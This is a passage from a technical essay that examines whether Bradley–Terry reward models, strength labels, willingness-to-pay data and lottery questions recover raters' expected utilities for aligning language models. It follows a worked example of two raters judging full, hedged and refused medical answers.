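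Whitfill and Slocum also point out that actual preference datasets typically compare any two responses only once, so the data don't show how often raters would choose one over the other. Without those frequencies, the fitted scale depends on comparisons across different pairs, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains. With a fixed set of items, the Bradley–Terry model recovers the rewards up to a constant, provided that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. But nearly every response in a language dataset is unique, so developers fit a neural network that scores responses by their features. *ResponseRank* also notes that if raters compare coding answers only with other coding answers, the data provide no basis for comparing rewards between coding and other subjects.

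The size of a reward gap thus depends partly on which responses the network treats as similar. A developer could avoid this by repeating each comparison, but strong preferences would require many repetitions. If Ann picks the full answer over the hedged one 97% of the time and the developer asks her 30 times, there is a 40% chance that she never picks the hedged answer, in which case the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is infinite.

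*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) examines a related problem, in which small errors in choice frequencies near 0% or 100% can cause large errors in the model's other predictions. Suppose raters choose response A over B 99% of the time, and B over C only 2% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will choose A over C 67% of the time. If they chose A over B 98% of the time instead, the prediction would be 50%.

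### How often and how much

More data would reduce these errors, but the fitted reward gap might still not measure how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements to a response. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Raters would pick the better version almost every time in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model would give both improvements about the same reward gap, even though the medical correction could save someone's life.

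Raters agree about the spelling mistake because it is easy to see, even though little depends on it. Conversely, two answers about drug doses may differ in a way that matters enormously but that only an expert would notice, and most raters would split almost evenly. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) ranks pairs of options in two ways, by how strongly a person prefers one option to the other and by how easily the person can compare them. A single utility function can represent both rankings only if they agree, so that the easy comparisons are also the ones with strong preferences. They don't agree for a rater who spots the spelling mistake at once but cares much more about the dose.

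Even if they did agree, the fitted reward would measure strength of preference. It would match the rater's expected-utility function only if the rater's relative risk attitude were neutral, which Dyer and Sarin's oranges example gives reason to doubt. A developer who treats choice frequencies as expected utilities therefore assumes both that frequency measures strength of preference and that strength of preference determines choices between lotteries. The errors from these two assumptions could cancel out, but only by luck.

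### Training treats the reward as a utility anyway

Developers train the model to maximize average reward, minus a KL penalty. Ignoring that penalty, training will replace a response that has a reward of 3 with an even chance of responses that have rewards of 0 and 7, because the gamble averages 3.5. The rater may never have agreed to such a trade.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that an algorithm that learns only which of two responses is better can't always select the most preferred model from those available. Two people can rank the responses exactly as Ann does and still disagree about whether the coin flip is better than the hedged answer. If the only available models are one that always gives the hedged answer and one that flips the coin, then whichever model the algorithm selects, one of the two people would prefer the other model.

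The same problem arises between prompts even if every response is certain. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's illustrations, one model corrects a medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while another makes improvements worth 0.2 each on two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the first is far better overall. Such trades occur during training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons while training a model by direct preference optimization, which fits the language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss. Whitfill and Slocum assume a single set of preferences, the developer's own, so the problem does not depend on disagreement between raters.

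In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) write that "Bradley-Terry rewards don't automatically correspond to utilities." They consider two responses that beat a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would probably see little difference between them, but when τ is 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10.

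To fix this, they train on log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of the reference response. This keeps the order of the responses but shrinks the gaps between very good ones, so in the example the odds change by a factor of only 1.01. In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, the transformed reward gave a better trade-off between winning comparisons and staying close to the starting model. But the formula comes from the developer's goal of producing responses that would beat the reference, not from evidence about how raters choose between lotteries.

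### The fitted rewards for Ann and Ben

Suppose the developer asks Ann and Ben about neighbouring pairs of responses many times and obtains these frequencies:

| Rater | Choice | Frequency | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Full answer over hedged answer | 97% | 3.48 |
| Ann | Hedged answer over refusal | 82% | 1.52 |
| Ben | Refusal over hedged answer | 98% | 3.89 |
| Ben | Hedged answer over full answer | 73% | 0.99 |

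These numbers could have a simple explanation. Ann looks for the dose, which only the full answer contains, so her first comparison is easy. The hedged answer and the refusal both refer the person elsewhere, and she sometimes confuses them when she reads quickly. Ben can see at a glance that a refusal contains no medical information, but he has to read closely to notice how much less the hedged answer reveals than the full one.

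Ann's gaps add up to 4.99, and the hedged answer is 1.52 above the refusal. On a scale from 0 to 1 this puts the hedged answer at 0.3. For Ben the calculation is 0.99 out of 4.89, or 0.2. The developer then takes half of each person's reward and adds them:

| | Full answer | Hedged answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, fitted reward | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ben, fitted reward | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Equal-weight sum of fitted rewards | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
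| Equal-weight sum of expected utilities | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The sum of the fitted rewards is 0.5 for a coin flip between the full answer and the refusal, twice its value for the hedged answer. But Ann and Ben both prefer the hedged answer to the coin flip, since its expected utility is 0.9 for Ann and 0.6 for Ben.

The developer gave each person's fitted reward a positive weight of 0.5. In terms of their actual expected utilities, however, the developer's scores are

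1 − 0.5 × u_Ann − 0.5 × u_Ben

This gives 1 − 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.25 for the hedged answer and 0.5 for each of the other two responses. So the scores have the form that Harsanyi's theorem describes, but with a weight of −0.5 on each person. When Ann and Ben both prefer one lottery to another, the developer has the opposite preference.

Training on these scores would make the model worse for both Ann and Ben. Suppose the starting model gives each of the three responses a third of the time, and τ is 0.1. After training, the model gives the hedged answer about 4% of the time and each of the others about 48%. Ann's expected utility falls from 0.63 to 0.52 and Ben's from 0.53 to 0.50. If the developer had trained on the sum of their expected utilities instead, the model would have given the hedged answer 86% of the time, raising Ann's expected utility to 0.84 and Ben's to 0.59.

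More comparisons of sure responses might not reveal the mistake. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that Ann will choose the full answer over the refusal 99.3% of the time. If she does, the model has passed every test that the three responses allow, but it still places the hedged answer at 0.3 instead of 0.9.

The transformation that Wang and colleagues propose doesn't settle the matter either, because its result depends on the reference response. It moves the hedged answer to 0.72 on Ann's scale if the reference is the refusal, and to only 0.35 if the reference is the full answer. Both versions fit the comparisons equally well, but the first predicts that Ann will reject the coin flip and the second predicts that she will accept it.

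The example is deliberately extreme. Ann's frequencies fit her expected utilities only if her judgments are about twenty times noisier when she compares the hedged answer with the refusal than when she compares it with the full answer. For Ben the factor is about six. Real raters' noise may vary less from pair to pair, but a developer can't tell from the fitted rewards, because they are fitted on the assumption that the noise is the same for every pair.

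### Predicting choices between lotteries

The developer can test this directly by using the rewards fitted to sure responses to predict choices between lotteries, then asking the rater to choose. The test needs a response that the rater ranks between their best and worst. On a scale where the worst response has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the middle response's fitted reward predicts the rater's break-even chance, which is the chance of the best response, with the worst otherwise, that the rater would find exactly as good as getting the middle response for sure. Ann's fitted rewards predict that she will give up the hedged answer for any lottery with more than a 30% chance of the full answer and a refusal otherwise, but she requires 90%. Ben's predicted break-even chance of a refusal is 20%, and his actual one is 60%.

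The developer should choose lotteries for which the prediction could turn out wrong. Everyone who ranks the responses as Ann does will prefer a lottery between the full and hedged answers to a certain refusal, because they rank both answers above a refusal. Such questions test only the order, so a high score on a test set full of them would be no evidence that the gaps are right. The coin flip is a much better question for Ann and Ben, because for each of them a 50% chance lies between the predicted and actual break-even chances.

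People also make errors when they choose between lotteries, so the developer has to repeat the questions. If Ann's fitted reward were her expected-utility function, and the same logistic errors affected her choices between lotteries, she would choose the hedged answer over the coin flip about 27% of the time. If her answers were also independent, the probability that she would choose it at least 15 times out of 20 would be roughly 1 in 80,000. If she chose it that often, the developer should reject the fitted scale.

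A Bradley–Terry reward could fail to predict Ann's lottery choices for several reasons. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) studies people who either choose between options or state what an option is worth to them. It finds that if errors need only average out to zero, one stable set of preferences can produce any pattern of answers across the two kinds of question. Something similar could happen when a rater moves from sure responses to lotteries. Ann might also misread the percentages. Or she might violate the expected-utility axioms, in which case no reward on responses would predict her choices. A developer can check for such violations by fitting utilities to some of her lottery choices and using them to predict the others. If these utilities succeed where the Bradley–Terry reward failed, she does have an expected-utility function and the comparisons gave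 the wrong one.

### Tests on language models and on people

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on the preferences that language models express. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. For most experiments they repeated each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to answer "A" or "B" regardless of content when they have no clear preference.

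Instead of a Bradley–Terry model, they used one that gives each outcome an average utility and its own amount of Gaussian noise, so two pairs with the same choice frequency can have different utility gaps. This relaxes the assumption that causes the problem for Ann and Ben, but it still requires the noise to be Gaussian.

One test of expected utility in language models used lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. It estimated each lottery's utility from the models' choices, then compared that estimate with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the lottery's prizes. The average discrepancy was smaller in larger models. A second version of the test used uncertain events with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. It compared the utility of that event with an average over the possible candidates. For these events, the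 correlation between the discrepancy and a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was −0.68.

That correlation shows that more capable models come closer to expected utility, but not that any particular model comes close enough for a developer to use its fitted utilities in Harsanyi's sum. A model might also answer questions with stated probabilities by calculating an average, which a person skimming two responses is unlikely to do. Mazeika and colleagues regard the result for events without stated probabilities as evidence that the models do more than calculate averages.

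High accuracy on sure outcomes can't replace a test on lotteries. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models on four subjects. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, with no model below 88.9% on any subject. The figure measures how well the utilities predict which outcome a model picks. Ann's fitted reward correctly predicts which of two sure responses she usually chooses, for every pair, but it is wrong about the coin flip. Lambert describes a similar mismatch in practice, where developers train reward models to classify preferences accurately, but accurate classification doesn't guarantee a better language model.

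Comparable tests on people who rate model responses are hard to find. Knox and colleagues collected choices from online workers who compared short stretches of a delivery vehicle's route, but the outcome of every move in that task was certain. The closest human evidence is much older and concerns money. In a 1951 experiment described by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Mosteller and Nogee asked people to accept or decline bets. They estimated utilities from the bets that people accepted about half the time, then examined the remaining decisions. People chose the option with the higher estimated utility more often when the gap in estimated utility was larger.

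The experiment supports part of what a developer needs, since it connects choice frequency to a utility derived from lotteries. But it shows only that the frequency rises with the utility gap, and a developer needs to know the exact curve. Sums of money are also unusually easy to compare. Responses differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else, so there are many more ways for a choice between them to be easy even when the difference in utility is small.

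### When the order is enough

Some researchers reply that none of this matters for a reward model's job. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that if the aim is to find the best response, the reward only has to put responses in the right order. *InfAlign* (2024) goes further and replaces the learned reward with a score between 0 and 1 that depends only on that order. The score is effectively a response's rank among those the starting model would give.

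They are right when a developer has one prompt and one rater, and the model always gives the response with the highest reward. Two rewards that rank the responses in the same order then lead to the same response. For example, Ann's fitted reward and her expected-utility function both rank the full answer highest. Aouad and colleagues confirm that the order is enough when τ is zero and the model's outputs are deterministic, but generally not otherwise.

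Ann's ranking can also be enough to compare some models that respond at random. Suppose a developer draws four responses instead of one and shows Ann the one she ranks highest. For any given response, this never lowers her chance of getting one at least as good. Economists call this stochastic dominance, and it means that everyone who shares her ranking will find the new lottery at least as good as the old one, whatever their expected-utility function. Neither the hedged answer nor the coin flip dominates the other, because the flip gives Ann a higher chance of both her favourite response and her least favourite, so her ranking alone can't determine which option she prefers. A score based on ranks does rank the two options, but only by spacing the responses according to how often the starting model gives them, which has nothing to do with what Ann wants.

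The defence is weakest when there are several raters, which is the case Harsanyi's theorem covers and the one where a developer would want to cite it. With two raters, ordering each person's responses correctly is not enough, even for a deterministic model. The sum of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities ranks the hedged answer first, but the sum of their fitted rewards ranks it last, even though the fitted rewards order each person's responses correctly.

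A Bradley–Terry reward would be an expected-utility function if each rater compared options by their expected utility plus a random error, and if the difference between the errors followed the same logistic distribution for every pair, including pairs with lotteries. This assumption is familiar in economics. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* notes that researchers often explain decisions under risk by adding errors to expected utility, although it doesn't make that assumption itself.

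If the assumption held and Ann's rewards kept the same overall range, she would pick the full answer over the hedged one only about 62% of the time, because she values the two almost equally. She would pick the hedged answer over a refusal about 99% of the time. Her actual frequencies are 97% and 82%, respectively.

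## Using ratings of preference strength and willingness to pay

Ann's fitted reward misplaced the hedged answer because it reflected how often she picked each response. A developer could instead ask her how much better one response is than another, and she could answer with a label, such as "slightly better", or a sum of money. Either answer can distinguish between preferences that look the same when raters only pick the better response. For example, a rater might always pick the corrected version of a response, whether the correction is to a spelling mistake or a drug dose, but call the first a slight improvement and the second a large one.

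### Adding strength labels to the loss

Meta used such labels early on. In *Llama 2* (2023), its researchers describe subtracting a margin m from the reward gap for each comparison:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

They set m to 3 when the rater called the chosen response "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 when the difference was negligible. They also tried margins a third as large.

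A margin makes training push the two rewards further apart. If the gap is 1, the push is 0.27 without a margin and 0.88 with a margin of 3. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer one response, 27 prefer the other, and all of them use the same label. The best-fitting gap is about 1 with no margin, 1.6 with a margin of 1, and 3.5 with a margin of 3. The raters' choices are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from the number the developer assigned to the label. Meta's researchers found that margins improved accuracy on clearly separated pairs, but also pushed scores towards two extremes.

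*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared this loss with a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by m. This has the same effect as counting a comparison m times. If the 73 raters say "much better" (3) and the 27 say "slightly better" (1), they count as 219 votes against 27, and the gap is 2.1. On RewardBench, which measures only how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7.

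Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, review these methods and a third, which treats each label as a probability that the chosen response is better. They object that none of the three includes a model of how people assign labels, and that developers pick the numbers by intuition. They instead learn the cut-offs between labels from the data. In their model, a rater says "much better" if the reward gap plus logistic noise exceeds the highest cut-off, "better" if it falls in the next interval down, and so on.

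| Method | Loss for one comparison | Numbers the developer picks |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(gap − m) | m, such as 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled | −m × log σ(gap) | m, such as 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap) | p, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |
| Learned cut-offs | −log(chance that gap plus noise falls in the label's interval) | None |

The learned cut-offs predict held-out labels to within one level about 85% of the time. Learning them removes one arbitrary choice, but the noise still sets the unit, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. A rater who always calls a spelling correction "slightly better" has a weak preference and very little noise. A model that assumes the same noise for every pair can't represent both.

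Developers have not settled on one method. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta dropped the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) still uses the scaled loss, with labels coded 1, 2 and 3. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a dataset that codes the same three labels as 1, 3 and 10. With that coding, the 73 raters who said "much better" would count as 730 votes, and the gap would be 3.3 instead of 2.1.

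Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, combine margins with a noise level that varies between prompts. They prove that a developer can separate noise from reward on a prompt only if the margins do not add up the way differences between rewards do. This is true even if the developer knows every margin and the exact value inside σ for every comparison. Meeting the condition usually takes several comparisons on the same prompt, and most prompts have only one pair. Of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data, 12 met it. They therefore estimate noise by pooling across prompts, and do not claim to recover the raters' true noise.

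### How reliable the labels are

For HelpSteer2, three to five raters labelled each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Their raw agreement on direction and strength was 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The developers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded pairs where those labels spanned more than two points or their average rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.878, and HelpSteer3 reports 0.890 after similar filtering. These figures are high largely because the developers removed the disagreements, so 0.489 is a better guide to how well one person's label predicts another's.

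The labels do agree with other judgments by the same people. Before comparing two responses, HelpSteer2's raters scored each one separately for helpfulness, and the difference between those scores correlated at 0.90 with the final preference label. This shows that raters are consistent within one sitting, but it is weaker evidence that they would give the same label a week later.

Khorasani and colleagues tested whether stronger labels are more reproducible. They held out one rater's label on each HelpSteer3 pair and looked at cases where the remaining raters agreed on which response was better. The held-out rater preferred the same response 96.35% of the time when the remaining labels averaged 1.5 or less in strength, and every time when they averaged more.

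The filter explains this perfect record. Three labels that span at most two points can have different signs only if two of them are 1 and the other is −1, or the reverse. So if two raters average more than 1, the filter has removed any pair on which the third disagreed with them. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that strength labels carry relevant information, but they do not conclude that the labels are equally spaced.

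Different groups of raters may also use the same words differently. In HelpSteer3, one company's raters most often chose "better", while another company's raters, who handled the multilingual prompts, gave labels that clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may train its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may be easier, so models differ less on them. If training is the reason, "better" from the first company may mean no more than "slightly better" from the second.

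The filter also creates a problem for a developer who wants to apply Harsanyi's theorem, because the theorem is about each person's own utilities. Ann would call the full answer much better than the refusal, and Ben would call it much worse. Their labels would be six points apart, so no filtered dataset could contain both for the same pair.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum argue that the labels on a rating scale don't represent definite amounts. A 5 on a five-point scale need not be five times as good as a 1, whereas $5 is worth five times as much as $1, at least if the value people place on small sums is proportional to the amount. They therefore ask raters how much they would pay for a better response.

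They want such data because they proved that knowing only which response is better isn't always enough to identify the best model. In the proof, two developers agree about which response is better on each of two prompts but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers can therefore prefer different models even though their comparisons are identical.

To avoid this, the developer needs rewards with a common unit across prompts, because doubling the rewards on one prompt alone can change which model scores higher. Each prompt can have its own zero, since adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt never changes which model scores higher.

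Whitfill and Slocum hired five raters, who gave more than 25,000 judgments on responses from Anthropic's preference data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The raters stated the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. For some items in the dataset, they instead valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The raters reported that giving an amount made each judgment take roughly 6–10% longer.

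If w is the stated amount, the reward minimizes the squared error

Σ (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

This formula contains no logistic curve, so the size of the gap between two rewards no longer depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose Ann would pay $3 to replace the refusal with the hedged answer, $2 to replace the hedged answer with the full one, and $5 to replace the refusal with the full one. Rewards of 0 for the refusal, 3 for the hedged answer and 5 for the full one fit perfectly. If she instead says $6 for replacing the refusal with the full answer, the method spreads the $1 discrepancy evenly across the three comparisons, giving rewards of 0, 3.33 and 5.67. The hedged answer moves only from 60% to 59% of the way from the refusal to the full answer.

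Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough accurate answers of this kind, training always selects the developer's most preferred model. On held-out judgments, their reward model's squared error was 55.92% lower than that of a model trained only on which response was better. This suggests that raters' amounts are predictable to some extent, and that a model trained only on choices predicts them poorly. But the comparison favours their model, because only theirs was trained on amounts, and it doesn't test whether the amounts predict choices between lotteries.

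They also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve. This argument is less convincing because the model assumes logistic errors when a rater judges one pair, but doesn't restrict how reward gaps vary across thousands of pairs.

### What the amounts changed in training

In the most direct experiment, two models gave different responses to three prompts, and raters said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum then checked which model each training method favoured. In a second experiment, they trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the collected data.

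| Test | Trained on order only | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the model the rater preferred, 401 trials | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Same, in the 48 trials where the methods disagreed | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Favoured the preferred response on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighting pairs by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
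| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The three-prompt experiment, the strongest evidence here, suggests that raters' stated amounts can be added across prompts to predict which whole model they prefer. The results for Mistral-7B are consistent with this, since training on amounts did better on important pairs and worse on matters of style. However, both versions were close to chance on held-out pairs overall, and the advantage of training on amounts varied with the training settings. With a weaker penalty for departing from the starting model, training on amounts reached 65% and training on order reached 50%, but both scored 34% with a stronger penalty.

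Whitfill and Slocum also ran a simulation in which a reward model, instead of people, supplied exact gaps. Training on those gaps produced an average reward 50% higher than training on order alone. This indicates how much accurate strength data would help, but people's answers are noisier.

None of these tests asked a rater to accept a risk. In the three-prompt experiment, the rater could see every response.

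### What the amounts assume

Whitfill and Slocum's proof assumes that utility is quasi-linear, meaning that a person's utility is the value of the response plus the amount of money they have left. Dyer and Sarin had already pointed out that willingness to pay measures strength of preference only under a condition of this kind. The value of an extra dollar must not depend on which response the person gets, nor the value of a better response on how much money they have.

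If this utility also governs choices under risk, the amounts Ann would pay also bear on how she would choose between lotteries. She would pay $3 to replace the refusal with the hedged answer, so the hedged answer is as good to her as a refusal plus $3. The full answer is as good as a refusal plus $5. A lottery with a 60% chance of the full answer and a refusal otherwise is then as good as a refusal plus a 60% chance of $5. If Ann values gambles on small sums at their average payoff, that chance is worth $3, and the lottery is as good as the hedged answer. Her break-even chance would then be 60%, and her expected utilities could be worked out from the amounts without asking her about lotteries.

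But Ann requires a 90% chance, so at least one of these assumptions is false for her. The assumption about gambles on small sums probably holds. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, note that utility is close to linear for moderate amounts of money. It is more doubtful that Ann treats a risk of leaving someone in pain without an answer the way she would treat a risk of losing $5.

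The raters also did not actually pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and actual payments did not differ greatly. A rater who doubles every amount changes only the unit, but one who exaggerates large improvements more than small ones also distorts their relative sizes, and this error carries over into the reward.

Another assumption is about how to compare different raters' units. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, and justify this by their result that multiplying a reward by a constant changes nothing. That result holds for one person's reward, but dividing Ann's amounts by one number and Ben's by another before fitting a single reward to both changes the fitted reward, because it decides how much each person counts. The standard deviation also depends on which prompts a rater saw. In the training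 data no two raters judged the same pair, so a rater whose pairs included many serious errors would have larger amounts and would be scaled down more.

This makes sense for Whitfill and Slocum's purpose, since they use the five raters only as imperfect measures of the developer's own preferences. On a small set of shared items, the raters' judgments matched about 67% of the time. A developer who cites Harsanyi has to decide how much of the remaining 33% is error and how much is real disagreement. They would also need a separate reward for each person whose preferences should count.

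### Converting strength into utility

Suppose Ann's amounts accurately measure her preference strength, so that the hedged answer is 0.6 of the way from the refusal to the full answer. Her expected utility for it is 0.9. The difference reflects her relative risk attitude, and converting one number into the other requires an assumption about the form of that attitude.

The simplest assumption is that a rater who is indifferent between a sure outcome and a lottery stays indifferent when all the outcomes involved improve by the same amount of preference strength. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, prove that under this assumption, for smooth scales, the expected-utility function u must be either a linear or an exponential function of the preference-strength value v.

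The reason is that if u = f(v), the condition forces −f″(v)/f′(v) to be the same number c everywhere. The slope f′(v) is then proportional to e^(−cv). Integrating, and setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, gives

u = (1 − e^(−cv)) / (1 − e^(−c))

When c is zero this becomes u = v, and the rater is relatively risk neutral. A positive c describes someone who dislikes the gamble itself, and a negative c someone who is drawn to it. For Ann, c is 3.4:

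u = (1 − e^(−3.4 × 0.6)) / (1 − e^(−3.4)) = 0.870 / 0.967 = 0.90

Other people could agree with Ann about the strength of every preference but require quite different odds:

| c | Relative risk attitude | Chance of the full answer needed to give up the hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Seeking | 48% |
| 0 | Neutral | 60% |
| 1 | Averse | 71% |
| 3.4 | Strongly averse | 90% |

Now suppose that for Ben the hedged answer is 0.3 of the way from the full answer to the refusal, and his c is 2.75. The formula gives him an expected utility of 0.6, as before. A developer who has measured both people's preference strength perfectly, and adds the results with equal weights, gets the following:

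| | Full answer | Hedged answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, preference strength | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben, preference strength | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Equal-weight sum of strengths | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Equal-weight sum of expected utilities | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The sum of strengths ranks a coin flip between the full answer and the refusal above the hedged answer, although Ann and Ben both prefer the hedged answer. The developer has given Ann's and Ben's expected utilities a weight of −0.1 each. Dyer and Sarin prove more generally that if a group's ranking of sure outcomes follows a weighted sum of strengths, and its ranking of lotteries follows a weighted sum of expected utilities, then everyone in the group must be relatively risk neutral. They call this "an extremely strong requirement".

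Harsanyi would have objected to Ann's 0.9, since he thought utilities should not include an attitude to risk itself. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* identifies a key assumption behind reading a utility as strength of preference. How much better one result of a gamble is than another must not depend on what would have happened if the gamble had turned out differently. People who feel regret or disappointment violate this assumption. Bouyssou and Vansnick list both feelings, along with a plain dislike of risk, among the reasons someone might give for letting utility differ from strength of preference.

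### Experiments on strength and risk

Researchers have measured both scales in the same people, and most found that they differ. Keller compared the two functions in 29 cases and found them identical in three. In ten cases the person was relatively risk averse, so even the direction of the difference varied. One person's relative risk attitude also differed between attributes, the separate qualities on which outcomes vary. Dyer and Sarin had conjectured that it would stay the same, and suggested that an analyst could ask a car buyer about gambles on cost and apply the same risk attitude to the car's appearance. If Keller's result holds for responses, a developer can't learn Ann's c from gambles on money and use it for medical answers.

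The study of 253 farmers' attitudes to price risk rejected a linear relation between the two scales in favour of an exponential one, which supports the form of the conversion formula. Most of the farmers were relatively risk seeking, unlike Ann. The average attitude did not change significantly between the study's two years, but individual farmers' results in the two years were only weakly correlated. Either individual attitudes shift or the method measures them poorly, and in both cases a developer could not rely on a value of c for long.

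The differences may come partly from how the questions are asked. Bouyssou and Vansnick cite a 1983 study by McCord and de Neufville in which the results of two methods of measuring expected utility differed from each other about as much as expected utility differed from preference strength. If measured expected utility depends on the method, a gap between it and another measure is hard to interpret.

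Abdellaoui and colleagues tested one explanation for this. According to prospect theory, people distort probabilities when they make choices. They typically treat a two-thirds chance of the better prize as if it were about 51%, but treat a one-third chance roughly as it is. Someone who analyses such choices by expected utility will mistake this distortion for a feature of the utilities.

They interviewed 47 economics students individually, using hypothetical sums that started at 5,000 French francs, about $830. One task measured preference strength without mentioning chance. Students named an amount that improved on the previous amount by as much as an earlier step had. Another task used gambles to find amounts equally spaced in utility, with a method that remains valid however people distort probabilities. The students adjusted a prize until a one-third chance of it just made up for a fixed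 loss in the other two-thirds of cases, and then repeated this from the new prize. After six steps, the amounts averaged 26,810 francs in the gambling task and 30,161 in the preference strength task. The differences were not statistically significant at any step.

To check this, 34 of the students also stated the sure amounts they considered as good as various gambles. The utilities calculated from these amounts matched the others when the chance of the better prize was one third. When the chance was two thirds, the utilities calculated using expected utility clearly differed from the others, but they matched once the researchers replaced two thirds with 0.51 in the calculation.

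This is the best evidence that preference strength and risky choice share one scale, but it has limits for a developer. The agreement holds for group averages, and the researchers got no significant results for individuals. With 47 people, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. And sums of money vary only in amount, unlike the responses a reward model learns from.

The finding also raises the question of whether Harsanyi's premises should apply to people's actual choices or to their choices corrected for distorted probabilities. If Ann requires a 90% chance only because 90% feels like 60% to her, then her corrected utility for the hedged answer is 0.6, the same as her preference strength. The developer could treat the distortion as a mistake and use strengths. Ben's corrected utility might likewise equal his preference strength, 0.3. He would then prefer the coin flip on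 reflection and disagree with Ann, so the sum of strengths would not override a unanimous preference. But if Ann and Ben stand by their choices after someone explains the odds, a developer who uses strengths overrides their shared preference. Abdellaoui and colleagues' data can't show which description fits a particular rater.

### Drawing conclusions from a margin

Suppose Ann calls the hedged answer "much better" than the refusal, and the full answer "slightly better" than the hedged one. If she uses the labels consistently, the first gap is larger, so the hedged answer is more than halfway from the refusal to the full answer on her preference-strength scale. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the developer codes the labels. If she is also relatively risk neutral or averse, her expected utility for the hedged answer is at least as high as its preference strength, so she must prefer it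 to a coin flip between the other two responses. If she is relatively risk seeking, as most of the farmers were, she might prefer the coin flip.

The developer should draw such conclusions from Ann's original labels, not from rewards trained with a margin, because the gaps between those rewards partly reflect the margins the developer chose. The labels also need to come from one person following one set of instructions, and to be taken before any filter removes the people who disagree.

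More precise conclusions depend on the numbers assigned to the labels. The hedged answer is 0.75 of the way up Ann's scale if the labels are coded as 1, 2 and 3, and 0.91 if they are coded as 1, 3 and 10. Even if she is relatively risk neutral, the first coding predicts that she would trade the hedged answer for an 80% chance of the full answer and a 20% chance of a refusal, while the second predicts that she would not. The developer has to ask her about that lottery to find out which prediction is right.

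## Asking raters to choose between lotteries of responses

The developer can't tell from comparisons, labels or sums of money how Ann would choose between lotteries, but can find out directly by asking her. Health economists have asked people such questions for decades to measure how bad different illnesses are, using a method they call the standard gamble.

### Finding the break-even chance

The developer offers Ann a choice between the hedged answer for certain and a gamble that gives either the full answer or a refusal, and varies the chance of the full answer until she finds the two options equally good. If the full answer is her best response, with utility 1, and the refusal is her worst, with utility 0, then that chance is her utility for the hedged answer.

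Ann could simply name the chance, but people answer more consistently when they only have to choose. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, therefore used four choices for each health state they studied, and found the break-even chance by bisection. After each choice, the developer drops the part of the range that the choice rules out and offers the midpoint of the rest:

| Question | Chance of full answer offered to Ann | Ann picks | Chance of refusal offered to Ben | Ben picks |
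|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Hedged answer | 50% | Hedged answer |
| 2 | 75% | Hedged answer | 75% | Gamble |
| 3 | 87.5% | Hedged answer | 62.5% | Gamble |
| 4 | 93.75% | Gamble | 56.25% | Hedged answer |

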